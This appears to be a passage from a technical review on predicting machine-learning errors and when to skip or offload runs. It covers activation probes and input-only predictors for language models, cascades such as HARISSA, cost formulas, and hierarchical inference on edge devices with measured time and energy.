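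Alkiek and colleagues compared the probes at the end of the answer with softmax confidence by ranking their system's answers with each and withholding the lowest-ranked 10%. On BBH, 11.3% of all answers were wrong before any were withheld. Ranking by the probability of the token sequence left 7.6%, and ranking by the tuned probe left 4.9%. Withholding answers at random would have left about 10.2%, so token confidence was useful, but it caught little more than half as many errors as the probe. The probe did better in five of six such comparisons and was about a percentage point behind token confidence in the sixth, on MedMCQA.

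*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tested four models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and found that probes after the answer did only 0.5 points better on average than probes before it. *HARISSA* likely found a larger gain because its models wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning, even in direct mode, while answering with only an option letter takes little computation beyond processing the prompt.

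### How far a question-only predictor carries over

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared the two stages that need less computation, testing a probe of the model's activations against an input-only predictor on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe averages the activations for questions the model answered correctly, subtracts the average for those it got wrong, and scores a new question by the position of its activations along the resulting direction. The input-only predictor was a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. Both were trained on trivia questions.

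On new trivia questions, the input-only predictor had a higher AUROC than the probe for five of the six models, with ranges of 76% to 85% and 73% to 83% respectively. The probe did better on questions about which country a city is in, with 73% to 88% against 66% to 71%, and on simple arithmetic, where it reached 78% to 86% and the input-only predictor was close to guessing or worse. The model's activations seem to contain a sign of familiarity that carries over between subjects, whereas the input-only predictor learns which trivia topics are hard. On word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, neither method got above about 60%.

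Question-only probes have also failed on familiar kinds of questions. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) tried to predict whether a model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, and its probes were close to random. Other probes succeed partly for trivial reasons. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming task. A designer should try predictors like prompt length, which don't require running the base network, before trying ones that do.

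A model has only a small advantage in predicting its own errors. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. A stronger outside model that sees the answer can predict a model's errors better than the model itself can. According to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers. Much of what these predictors learn is how hard a question is for models in general, which is encouraging for anyone designing a separate predictor.

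### Routers and cascades

Most systems that predict a language model's errors are meant to save money by using a small model when it is good enough and a larger one otherwise. A prompt router chooses the model before any model answers. RouteLLM, for example, learns from human preferences which prompts need the stronger of two models. A cascade runs the small model first and passes the question to a larger one if the answer looks doubtful. FrugalGPT does this with a text classifier that grades the answer, and Self-REF trains the small model to add a confidence token.

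The *HARISSA* system combines both ideas. It goes through the available models from cheapest to most expensive, as follows:

1. A probe at the end of the prompt estimates whether the current model will succeed. If the estimate is too low, the system skips this model without writing anything.
2. Otherwise the model answers, and a second probe estimates whether the answer is right.
3. If that estimate is high enough, the system keeps the answer. If not, it moves to the next model.
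4. If the last answer also looks doubtful, the system can hand the question to a person.

Alkiek and colleagues tested it with Qwen 3.5 models of 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and with each check removed. No question went to a person. Each cell gives accuracy and average time per question.

| Task | FrugalGPT cascade | Answer check only | Prompt check only | Both checks | 4B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
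| MedQA | 69.4%, 11.4 s | 75.5%, 13.3 s | 77.3%, 10.1 s | 81.8%, 11.6 s | 78.8%, 9.8 s |
| MedMCQA | 59.7%, 9.9 s | 58.1%, 8.0 s | 59.3%, 7.2 s | 60.2%, 7.1 s | 63.1%, 7.8 s |
| BBH | 71.4%, 6.8 s | 89.1%, 11.8 s | 88.4%, 7.8 s | 91.3%, 8.1 s | 82.8%, 5.7 s |

On both medical tasks, checking the prompt gave higher accuracy in less time than checking the answer, even though the prompt probe is the weaker predictor. On BBH, checking the prompt was 0.7 points less accurate but took a third less time. Checking the answer was at a disadvantage because its cascade runs the smallest model on every question. That model got only 46% of the MedQA questions right and took 5.8 seconds on each, more than half as long as the 4B model. On BBH it was slower than the 4B model because it wrote more than twice as many tokens.

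A designer could also do without a predictor, as in the last column. The 4B model alone was faster and more accurate than FrugalGPT on all three tasks, so the 12 points by which *HARISSA* beats FrugalGPT on MedQA mostly reflect a bad choice of first model. A fairer baseline would send questions at random to the 4B or the 27B model, in proportions that give the same average time. From the study's single-model results, this baseline would score about 80% on MedQA and 85% on BBH, so the two checks together add roughly 2 and 6 points. On MedMCQA, a random mixture of the 2B and 4B models would do as well as the full system.

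Checking the answer worked better than deciding from the prompt when the first attempt was quick. In another test, a single 4B model could answer directly or reason at length, which took about eight times as long on MedQA. A system that always answered directly first, and reasoned only when the check flagged that answer as likely wrong, scored 85.7% in 33.0 seconds. Deciding from the prompt alone scored 85.2% in 55.1 seconds. A wasted direct answer takes 9.8 seconds, compared with 81 for an unnecessary round of reasoning, so it is worth answering first to use the better predictor. Tuning could have combined both checks, but it produced a system that never skipped the direct answer.

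Routing from the prompt therefore works better than routing from the answer when the small model takes nearly as long to run as the next one, when it often fails, and when its failures can be predicted from the question. All the prompt checks in these tests used the language models' own activations, which took 0.23 seconds to compute for the three smaller models together. A router that used only the text of the prompt would have saved that time too, but it would have had little information for predicting errors on the medical questions.

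Other work gives little reason to prefer elaborate routers. According to *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025), Ramirez and colleagues found in 2024 that simple confidence measures worked well, compared with trained routers, for identifying hard questions to pass to a stronger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark in which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple baselines.

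Several systems, including *HARISSA*, check both the prompt and the answer. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes one that sorts prompts into groups, skips the small model for groups it usually fails on, and checks each answer in the other groups. Another, SATER, trains the models to give short answers and to decline questions when their confidence is low.

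### Whether later training weakens token confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The later training rewards particular answers, which can raise their probability regardless of the model's uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in models trained with human feedback, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were badly calibrated. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three tests. Much of the miscalibration therefore came from the scale of the logits, which affects the ranking of answers much less.

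Temperature scaling still helps newer systems. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), it improved the choice between a small and a large language model on all five data sets, whatever share of the questions went to the small model.

Rescaling can't help if the probabilities no longer differ between right and wrong answers. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the small models' average token entropy was near zero for both correct and incorrect answers, so no threshold on it could separate them. Later training may be the cause, but so may the averaging, since a few uncertain tokens barely change an average over hundreds of easy ones.

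The evidence from other current models is less discouraging. Qwen 3.5 4B has had such later training, and on BBH about 37% of its answers with the lowest token confidence were wrong, compared with 11% of all its answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* compared pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions, using activation probes instead of token probabilities. Probes applied after the answer had a higher AUROC on the pretrained version at two model sizes and on the instruction-trained version at the other two.

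Further training can also make errors easier to predict if that is its aim. The tuning in *HARISSA* raised the answer probe's AUROC on direct MedQA answers from 71.6% to 84.0% and changed the models' accuracy by at most 1.7 points on any task. This tuning requires access to the model's weights and a set of graded answers, so a customer who uses a closed model through an interface can't do it.

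## What a full run costs and when skipping it pays

In the language-model cascades, checking the prompt often worked better than checking the answer because it avoided long runs by models that were likely to fail. In other systems, whether it helps to predict failure before a run depends on the resources the run uses and on what happens to the inputs that skip it.

If a system needs the base network's answer anyway, reading the network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) adds almost no computation. An input-only predictor adds its own computation to every input and avoids a run of the base network only on the inputs it sends to the fallback. Even a very small predictor that diverts 5% of the inputs can avoid at most 5% of the runs.

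### The cost per input

Let F be the cost of a full run, B the cost of using the fallback and L the loss from an uncaught error. A check after the run diverts a share r of the inputs and leaves uncaught errors on a share e. The average cost per input is

$$C_{\text{after}} = F + rB + eL$$

An input-only predictor costs G, diverts a share r′ before the run and leaves uncaught errors on a share e′. The average cost is then

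$$C_{\text{before}} = G + (1 - r')F + r'B + e'L$$

Both formulas need all costs in the same unit, such as euros, and assume that the fallback is always right.

Suppose a full run costs F = 1, the input-only predictor costs G = 0.05, each diverted input costs B = 5 and each remaining error costs L = 10. Each check diverts 20% of the inputs. If the confidence check leaves errors on 3% of the inputs, its average cost per input is 1 + 1 + 0.30 = 2.30. The input-only predictor skips the full run on the inputs it diverts, so if it leaves errors on 5% of the inputs, it costs 0.05 + 0.80 + 1 + 0.50 = 2.35, more than the confidence check. If it leaves errors on only 4%, it costs 2.25, less than the confidence check.

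When both checks divert the same share, subtracting one formula from the other shows that skipping the run pays if

$$G + (e' - e)L < rF$$

The right side is 0.20 in the example, so skipping the full run is worthwhile only if the input-only predictor leaves at most 1.5 extra errors uncaught per 100 inputs. If an error cost 100 instead of 10, the limit would be 0.15 per 100 inputs.

Either check is worth using only if it also gives a lower total cost than running the base network unchecked. If the base network is wrong on 15% of inputs, the unchecked cost is 1 + 1.5 = 2.50, and both checks lower it. If it is wrong on only 10%, the unchecked cost is 2.00, and diverting a fifth of the inputs raises it.

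An input-only predictor should divert inputs at a lower chance of error than a confidence check, because it acts before the full run. After the run, Chow's rule applies, and the fallback is worth using if the chance of error is above B/L, or 50% here. Before the run, using the fallback also saves F, so the threshold drops to (B − F)/L, or 40%. If F is as large as B, the threshold is zero, and the system should never run the base network.

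More elaborate confidence scores multiply F. In the example, an ensemble of five networks would bring the total to at least 6.00, even if it caught every error. The seven runs of Kalita and Singh's consistency score would bring it to at least 8.00. Doing these runs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the energy used. An input-only predictor as large as the base network, such as HP-Net, has G = F and brings the total to at least 2.80.

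### A small network on the device and a large one on a server

Many cameras and sensors can run only a small network (the base network) but can send difficult inputs to a large one on a server (the fallback). Engineers call this offloading. Hierarchical inference is a cascade of the two networks in which the device offloads an input only when the base network's answer is doubtful.

Behera, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Decision Module Selection for Hierarchical Inference in Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, compared checks before and after the small network. On the device they assumed a 311-kilobyte ResNet that classifies 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The server had ViT-H/14, a very large vision transformer with a reported accuracy of 99.5%. They tried three kinds of check:

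1. A threshold on the small network's MSP, with or without temperature scaling.
2. A logistic regression, support vector machine or random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) that receives the softmax outputs.
3. The same three types of classifier applied to the raw image before the small network runs.

They chose simple classifiers because a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in sensors, has very little memory. To get failure labels, they ran the small network on 10,000 images it had not trained on, then discarded correct answers until there were as many errors as correct answers. At 85% accuracy this leaves about 3,000 images, and they used 80% of those to train the classifiers.

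Behera and colleagues set the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of offloading to 0.5, the same ratio as in the example above. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 3.7% to 0.6% and moved the best MSP threshold from 0.55 to 0.50, the value Chow's rule gives for these costs. When they set the cost of the local run to zero and varied the cost of offloading, logistic regression on the softmax outputs gave the lowest total cost for most offloading costs between 0.2 and 0.7.

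They then kept offloading at 0.5 and raised the cost of the local run:

| Cost of a local run, as a share of offloading | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.7 | Run the small network on every image, then apply logistic regression to its softmax outputs |
| About 0.7 to 0.9 | Classify the raw image first, and run the small network only if the image looks easy |
| Above about 0.9 | Offload every image |

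Skipping a run of the small network saves more as each run requires more compute, but soon the network is not worth running at all. An input-only predictor is therefore the best choice only within a narrow range of compute per run.

Even this narrow range may be too wide. Just below a ratio of 0.9, a local run costs 0.45, only 0.05 less than offloading. Accepting local answers is therefore worthwhile only if at most about 5% of them are wrong. The small network is wrong on 15% of all images, so the raw-image classifiers would have to select images on which its error rate is a third of that. That would be surprisingly good for such simple classifiers trained on about 2,400 images.

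The study was a simulation with assigned costs, and Behera and colleagues left measurements on real devices to later work.

### Measured time and energy

Later the same year, *Exploring the Boundaries of On-Device Inference* (Behera, Daubaris and colleagues, 2024) reported those measurements, taken with a power analyser during local runs and offloading on several devices. The Coral Micro is a microcontroller board with a neural-network accelerator, the Raspberry Pi 4B is a small computer without one, and the Jetson Orin Nano has a graphics processor. The devices offloaded images over Wi-Fi to a server with an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The ratios in the table divide the cost of a local run by the cost of offloading.

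| Images and local network | Device | Local run | Offloading | Ratio, time | Ratio, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | Coral Micro | 1.5 ms, 2.1 mJ | 10.4 ms, 14.6 mJ | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | Raspberry Pi | 1.6 ms, 6.2 mJ | 9.7 ms, 27.7 mJ | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | Jetson | 0.2 ms, 1.4 mJ | 8.2 ms, 55.9 mJ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | Coral Micro | 6.5 ms, 9.9 mJ | 10.4 ms, 14.6 mJ | 0.62 | 0.67 |
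| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | Raspberry Pi | 14.4 ms, 55.6 mJ | 9.7 ms, 27.7 mJ | 1.48 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | Jetson | 0.6 ms, 5.5 mJ | 8.2 ms, 55.9 mJ | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Coral Micro | 168 ms, 231 mJ | 84 ms, 145 mJ | 1.99 | 1.59 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Raspberry Pi | 228 ms, 977 mJ | 29 ms, 112 mJ | 7.92 | 8.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Jetson | 0.8 ms, 10.6 mJ | 16.5 ms, 125 mJ | 0.05 | 0.08 |

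None of these ratios lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the range in which raw-image classifiers performed best in the simulation. That range is only a rough guide because it depends on the assumed cost of an error, but most of the measured ratios are so far outside it that a moderate change in its limits would make little difference.

A system that ran ResNet-8 on the Raspberry Pi and offloaded doubtful images classified 95.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, taking 3.8 milliseconds and using 12.6 millijoules per image. ResNet-56 alone on the same device classified 93.7% correctly, took almost four times as long and used more than four times the energy.

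An input-only predictor could hardly have improved on this. The measured times imply that the system offloaded about 23% of the images. Skipping ResNet-8 on all of those would save 0.4 of the 3.8 milliseconds, before counting the predictor's own time. Even a predictor that took no time would lose this saving if it had to offload 27% of the images to reach the same accuracy. On the Jetson, ResNet-8 takes 0.17 milliseconds, so skipping it would save almost nothing.

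On ImageNet, running ResNet-18 on the Raspberry Pi takes eight times as long as offloading and is right on only 70% of images, compared with 87% for the server's model. An input-only predictor could only choose which images to give to this slower, less accurate network, so offloading everything is better for both speed and accuracy. A designer might still want a local network for privacy or for when the connection fails.

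Behera and colleagues counted only the energy used by the device, which makes sense if it runs on a battery. An operator who also pays for the server has a higher B than the table suggests, and so has more reason to keep easy images on the device.

### Why the number of operations is a poor measure of cost

Researchers often measure how much computation a run takes in multiply-accumulate operations, which they can count without testing on a device. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026), for example, puts a series of small two-class networks before MobileNetV2, a network designed for weak hardware. It orders the small networks to minimize the expected number of operations, within limits on memory, delay and lost accuracy.

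Which of two networks runs faster can depend on the device, even though each needs a fixed number of operations. Behera and colleagues found that AlexNet classified a CIFAR-10 image in 4.8 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, three times faster than ResNet-56. On the Coral Micro, it took 69 milliseconds, more than ten times as long as ResNet-56.

*Adaptive AI Task Partitioning and Safe Offloading in Heterogeneous Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) also reports that MobileNetV2 took 72 milliseconds on a weak device, while VGG16, an older and much larger network, took 667. On a cloud server the order reversed, with MobileNetV2 taking 4.2 milliseconds and VGG16 taking 1.2. An input-only predictor with few operations might therefore save little time on a powerful server. The energy figures for the weak device are exactly 12 watts multiplied by the running time, so they add no further evidence.

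Energy depends on how long a task takes as well as on power, so a lower-power option can use more energy. The Jetson used 1.7 millijoules for ResNet-8 in its 7-watt mode but 1.4 in its 15-watt mode, which finished sooner. The choice of radio mattered far more. Bluetooth drew less power than Wi-Fi on the Raspberry Pi, but sending a CIFAR-10 image and receiving the answer took 177 milliseconds instead of 2.7, and used 395 millijoules instead of 7.4. With Bluetooth, running even the comparatively inefficient ResNet-56 locally would use much less energy than offloading.

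Preparing the input can also take longer than running the network. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) timed networks that detect birds in audio recordings. Turning three seconds of sound into a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time, took 32 milliseconds, and each of the two smallest networks took another 21. With those networks, a predictor that works from the same spectrogram could save at most 40% of the time on recordings that skip the network. With the largest network, which took 398 milliseconds, it could save about 90%.

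Language models use much more energy per run. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) measured 40 to 212 joules per answer on a Raspberry Pi 5, for models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. That is at least 6,000 times the energy ResNet-8 needed for an image on the older Raspberry Pi. An input-only predictor that used one joule would need more than 100 times as much energy as the image classifier, but it would add at most 2.5% to the energy of a language model's answer.

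### Stopping partway through the network

A system can also stop a run partway. A network with early exits has small classifiers, called side branches, attached to its intermediate layers. If a branch's maximum softmax probability (MSP) is high enough, the system accepts that branch's answer and skips the remaining layers.

If the layers up to the branch cost F₁, the rest cost F₂ and a share a of the inputs exit early, the average cost of the network is

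$$F_1 + (1 - a)F_2$$

With F₁ = 0.4, F₂ = 0.6 and 70% of inputs exiting early, this gives an average computation per input of 0.58 instead of 1. Early exits save computation on easy inputs, whereas an input-only predictor saves it on inputs that the network will probably get wrong. Most networks in use are right far more often than wrong, so early exits can usually save computation on many more inputs.

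Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021) combined early exits with offloading in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*. They added three side branches to MobileNetV2 and tested it on photographs in 257 classes. The device accepted a branch's answer if its MSP was at least 0.8. If no branch reached 0.8, the device sent its intermediate features to the cloud, which ran the remaining layers. The first branch rarely reached 0.8, so it saved little.

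Blur and noise tend to lower the branches' confidence, so the device offloads more images. Pacheco and colleagues therefore trained separate branches for blurred and for noisy images. A small network uses each image's frequency spectrum to select the appropriate branches. It sees only the input, but it predicts the type of distortion, not whether the base network will be wrong.

The special branches usually let the device classify more images without sending them to the cloud. With the strongest blur, however, the branches trained on clean photographs kept more images on the device and were much less accurate. Their confidence stayed above 0.8 on many images they misclassified, and the device never sent those images to the cloud.

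Behera and colleagues also added early exits to their system on the Raspberry Pi. With ResNet-8, the time per image fell from 3.8 to 2.7 milliseconds. With ResNet-56, which has more layers to skip, it fell from 15.2 to 6.1 milliseconds, and energy use fell by 60%. They set the exit thresholds so that the system just reached 90% accuracy. The ResNet-8 system without early exits had reached 95.9%, so some of the saving came from accepting more errors. Early exits without offloading did not reach 90% at any threshold.

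Skipping layers also requires hardware that can branch efficiently. The Coral Micro's accelerator can't run the instruction used to decide whether to exit. On the Jetson, the early-exit networks were slower than the full ones until Behera and colleagues changed how they converted the models.

### Choosing the cut-off during use

The best threshold depends on the error rate at each level of confidence and on the cost of offloading, and both can change after installation. *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (Moothedath, Champati and Gross, 2023) presents a method that adjusts an MSP threshold during use. The paper simplifies the costs by subtracting the part common to every input. In the earlier example, a correct local answer costs 1, offloading after the run costs 6 and an uncaught error costs 11. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 gives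 0, 0.5 and 1.

The cost of the run, F, drops out of this calculation. That is correct for choosing a confidence cut-off, but it means the calculation doesn't determine whether the network should have run at all. Moothedath and colleagues assume that every input goes through the local network first, because otherwise the device could infer nothing about the input. But an input-only predictor can detect at least visible problems, such as over-exposure, without running the network.

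A newer policy, from *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (Chattopadhyay, Sutar and colleagues, 2025), groups inputs by their MSP. At first the device offloads everything and compares the server's answers with its own. It stops offloading a group once there is enough evidence that its chance of error on that group is below the cost of offloading. Because accuracy generally rises with confidence, evidence about one group also counts for every group with higher confidence, so the policy needs fewer trials.

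Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure a policy's regret, the extra loss it incurs while learning compared with the best fixed threshold. The guaranteed limit on regret grew as T^(2/3) for earlier policies, where T is the number of inputs, but grows as log T for theirs. Going from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies the older limit by 100 but only doubles the new one, leaving aside constant factors. A simplified version of their policy needs the same small amount of computation for every input, however many confidence levels there are.

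The method learns the error rate at each confidence level, so it needs confidence scores that rank inputs well, even if they are uncalibrated. The policy assumes that the network is wrong less often at high confidence than at low confidence. This assumption fails if a change in the inputs reverses that pattern.

One threshold on the MSP is not enough when the two possible errors of a yes-or-no classifier have different costs. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, derive two thresholds for this case. Let f be the calibrated probability that the event is present, β the cost of offloading, δ₁ the cost of a false alarm and δ₋₁ the cost of a miss. The system should offload when

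$$\frac{\beta}{\delta_{-1}} \le f < 1 - \frac{\beta}{\delta_1}$$

If offloading has a loss of 0.3, a false alarm 0.7 and a miss 1, the system should offload when f, the predicted probability of "yes", is between 0.30 and 0.57. An input with f = 0.35 has a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.65, and the system should offload it because answering "no" risks a miss, the error with the higher loss. An input with f = 0.60 has a lower MSP, 0.60, but the system should answer "yes" without offloading. No single MSP threshold can make both decisions. When the two errors have the same loss, the rule becomes Chow's rule.

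For uncalibrated classifiers, Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues learn both thresholds during use. Their policy also offloads a small random share of the inputs that look clear, because the device would otherwise get no feedback on the answers it accepts.

Some systems limit offloading with a quota. *Real-Time Edge Classification* (Chakrabarti, Guérin and colleagues, 2020) describes a warehouse camera that photographs packages five times per second and must classify each image before taking the next. Because the cameras share a network, each can send only one image in five on average, and at most three in a row after a quiet period. Sending a moderately doubtful image may use up the quota needed for a more doubtful one a second later, so the best threshold depends on how much of the quota is left.

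When the allowance runs out, the camera has to use its local answer, so an input-only predictor could let it skip the local run only on images it is guaranteed to be able to send.

### When the larger model does no better

The cost formulas assume that the fallback is always right, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume the same about the server. In measurements by Behera and colleagues, the server's ImageNet model was wrong on 13% of all images, and probably on a larger share of those that were difficult for the small network. Offloading an error may therefore incur B and still cause the loss L.

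Low confidence in the small model's answer also doesn't mean the large model will do better. Suppose the small model is right on 40% of night photographs and 60% of crowded daytime scenes, and the large model is right on 45% and 95%. If the small model's confidence is accurate, a policy based on it will offload the night photographs first. Offloading 100 of them would gain 5 correct answers on average, while offloading 100 daytime scenes would gain 35.

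Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore define the reward for offloading as the reduction in loss:

$$R(x, y) = L(W(x), y) - L(S(x), y)$$

W is the weak classifier on the device, S is the strong one on the server, and L is now the loss from each classifier's output when the true class is y. The reward is zero if both classifiers make the same mistake, and negative if only the strong one is wrong. The device can't calculate the reward for a new image because it has neither the true class nor the strong classifier's output, so it has to estimate the reward from the weak classifier's output.

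Zhang, Oymak and Chen (2021), in *Post-hoc Models for Performance Estimation of Machine Learning Inference*, trained a model to predict this kind of gain for object detectors. They measured each detector's performance on an image by F₁ score. The model's inputs were summaries of the device's boxes, such as their number, sizes and confidence, and a few image properties, such as the number of corners. The system then offloaded the images with the largest predicted gain.

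Low confidence was a useful guide to which images to offload, but predicting the gain from offloading worked slightly better. It gave an average F₁ score 0.010 higher when the system offloaded 20% of the images and 0.013 higher at 40%. For scale, Zhang, Oymak and Chen give the average difference between the device's and the server's detectors as 0.147.

The detector's outputs also generally correlated more strongly with its performance than the image properties did. This is further evidence against very simple input-only predictors, although a network trained on the whole image could use much more information than a corner count.

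A designer can also change the fallback model. *Ask the Expert* (2026) sends images that a small vision transformer is uncertain about to a specially trained expert model on a nearby device, and compares this with sending them to a general-purpose model.
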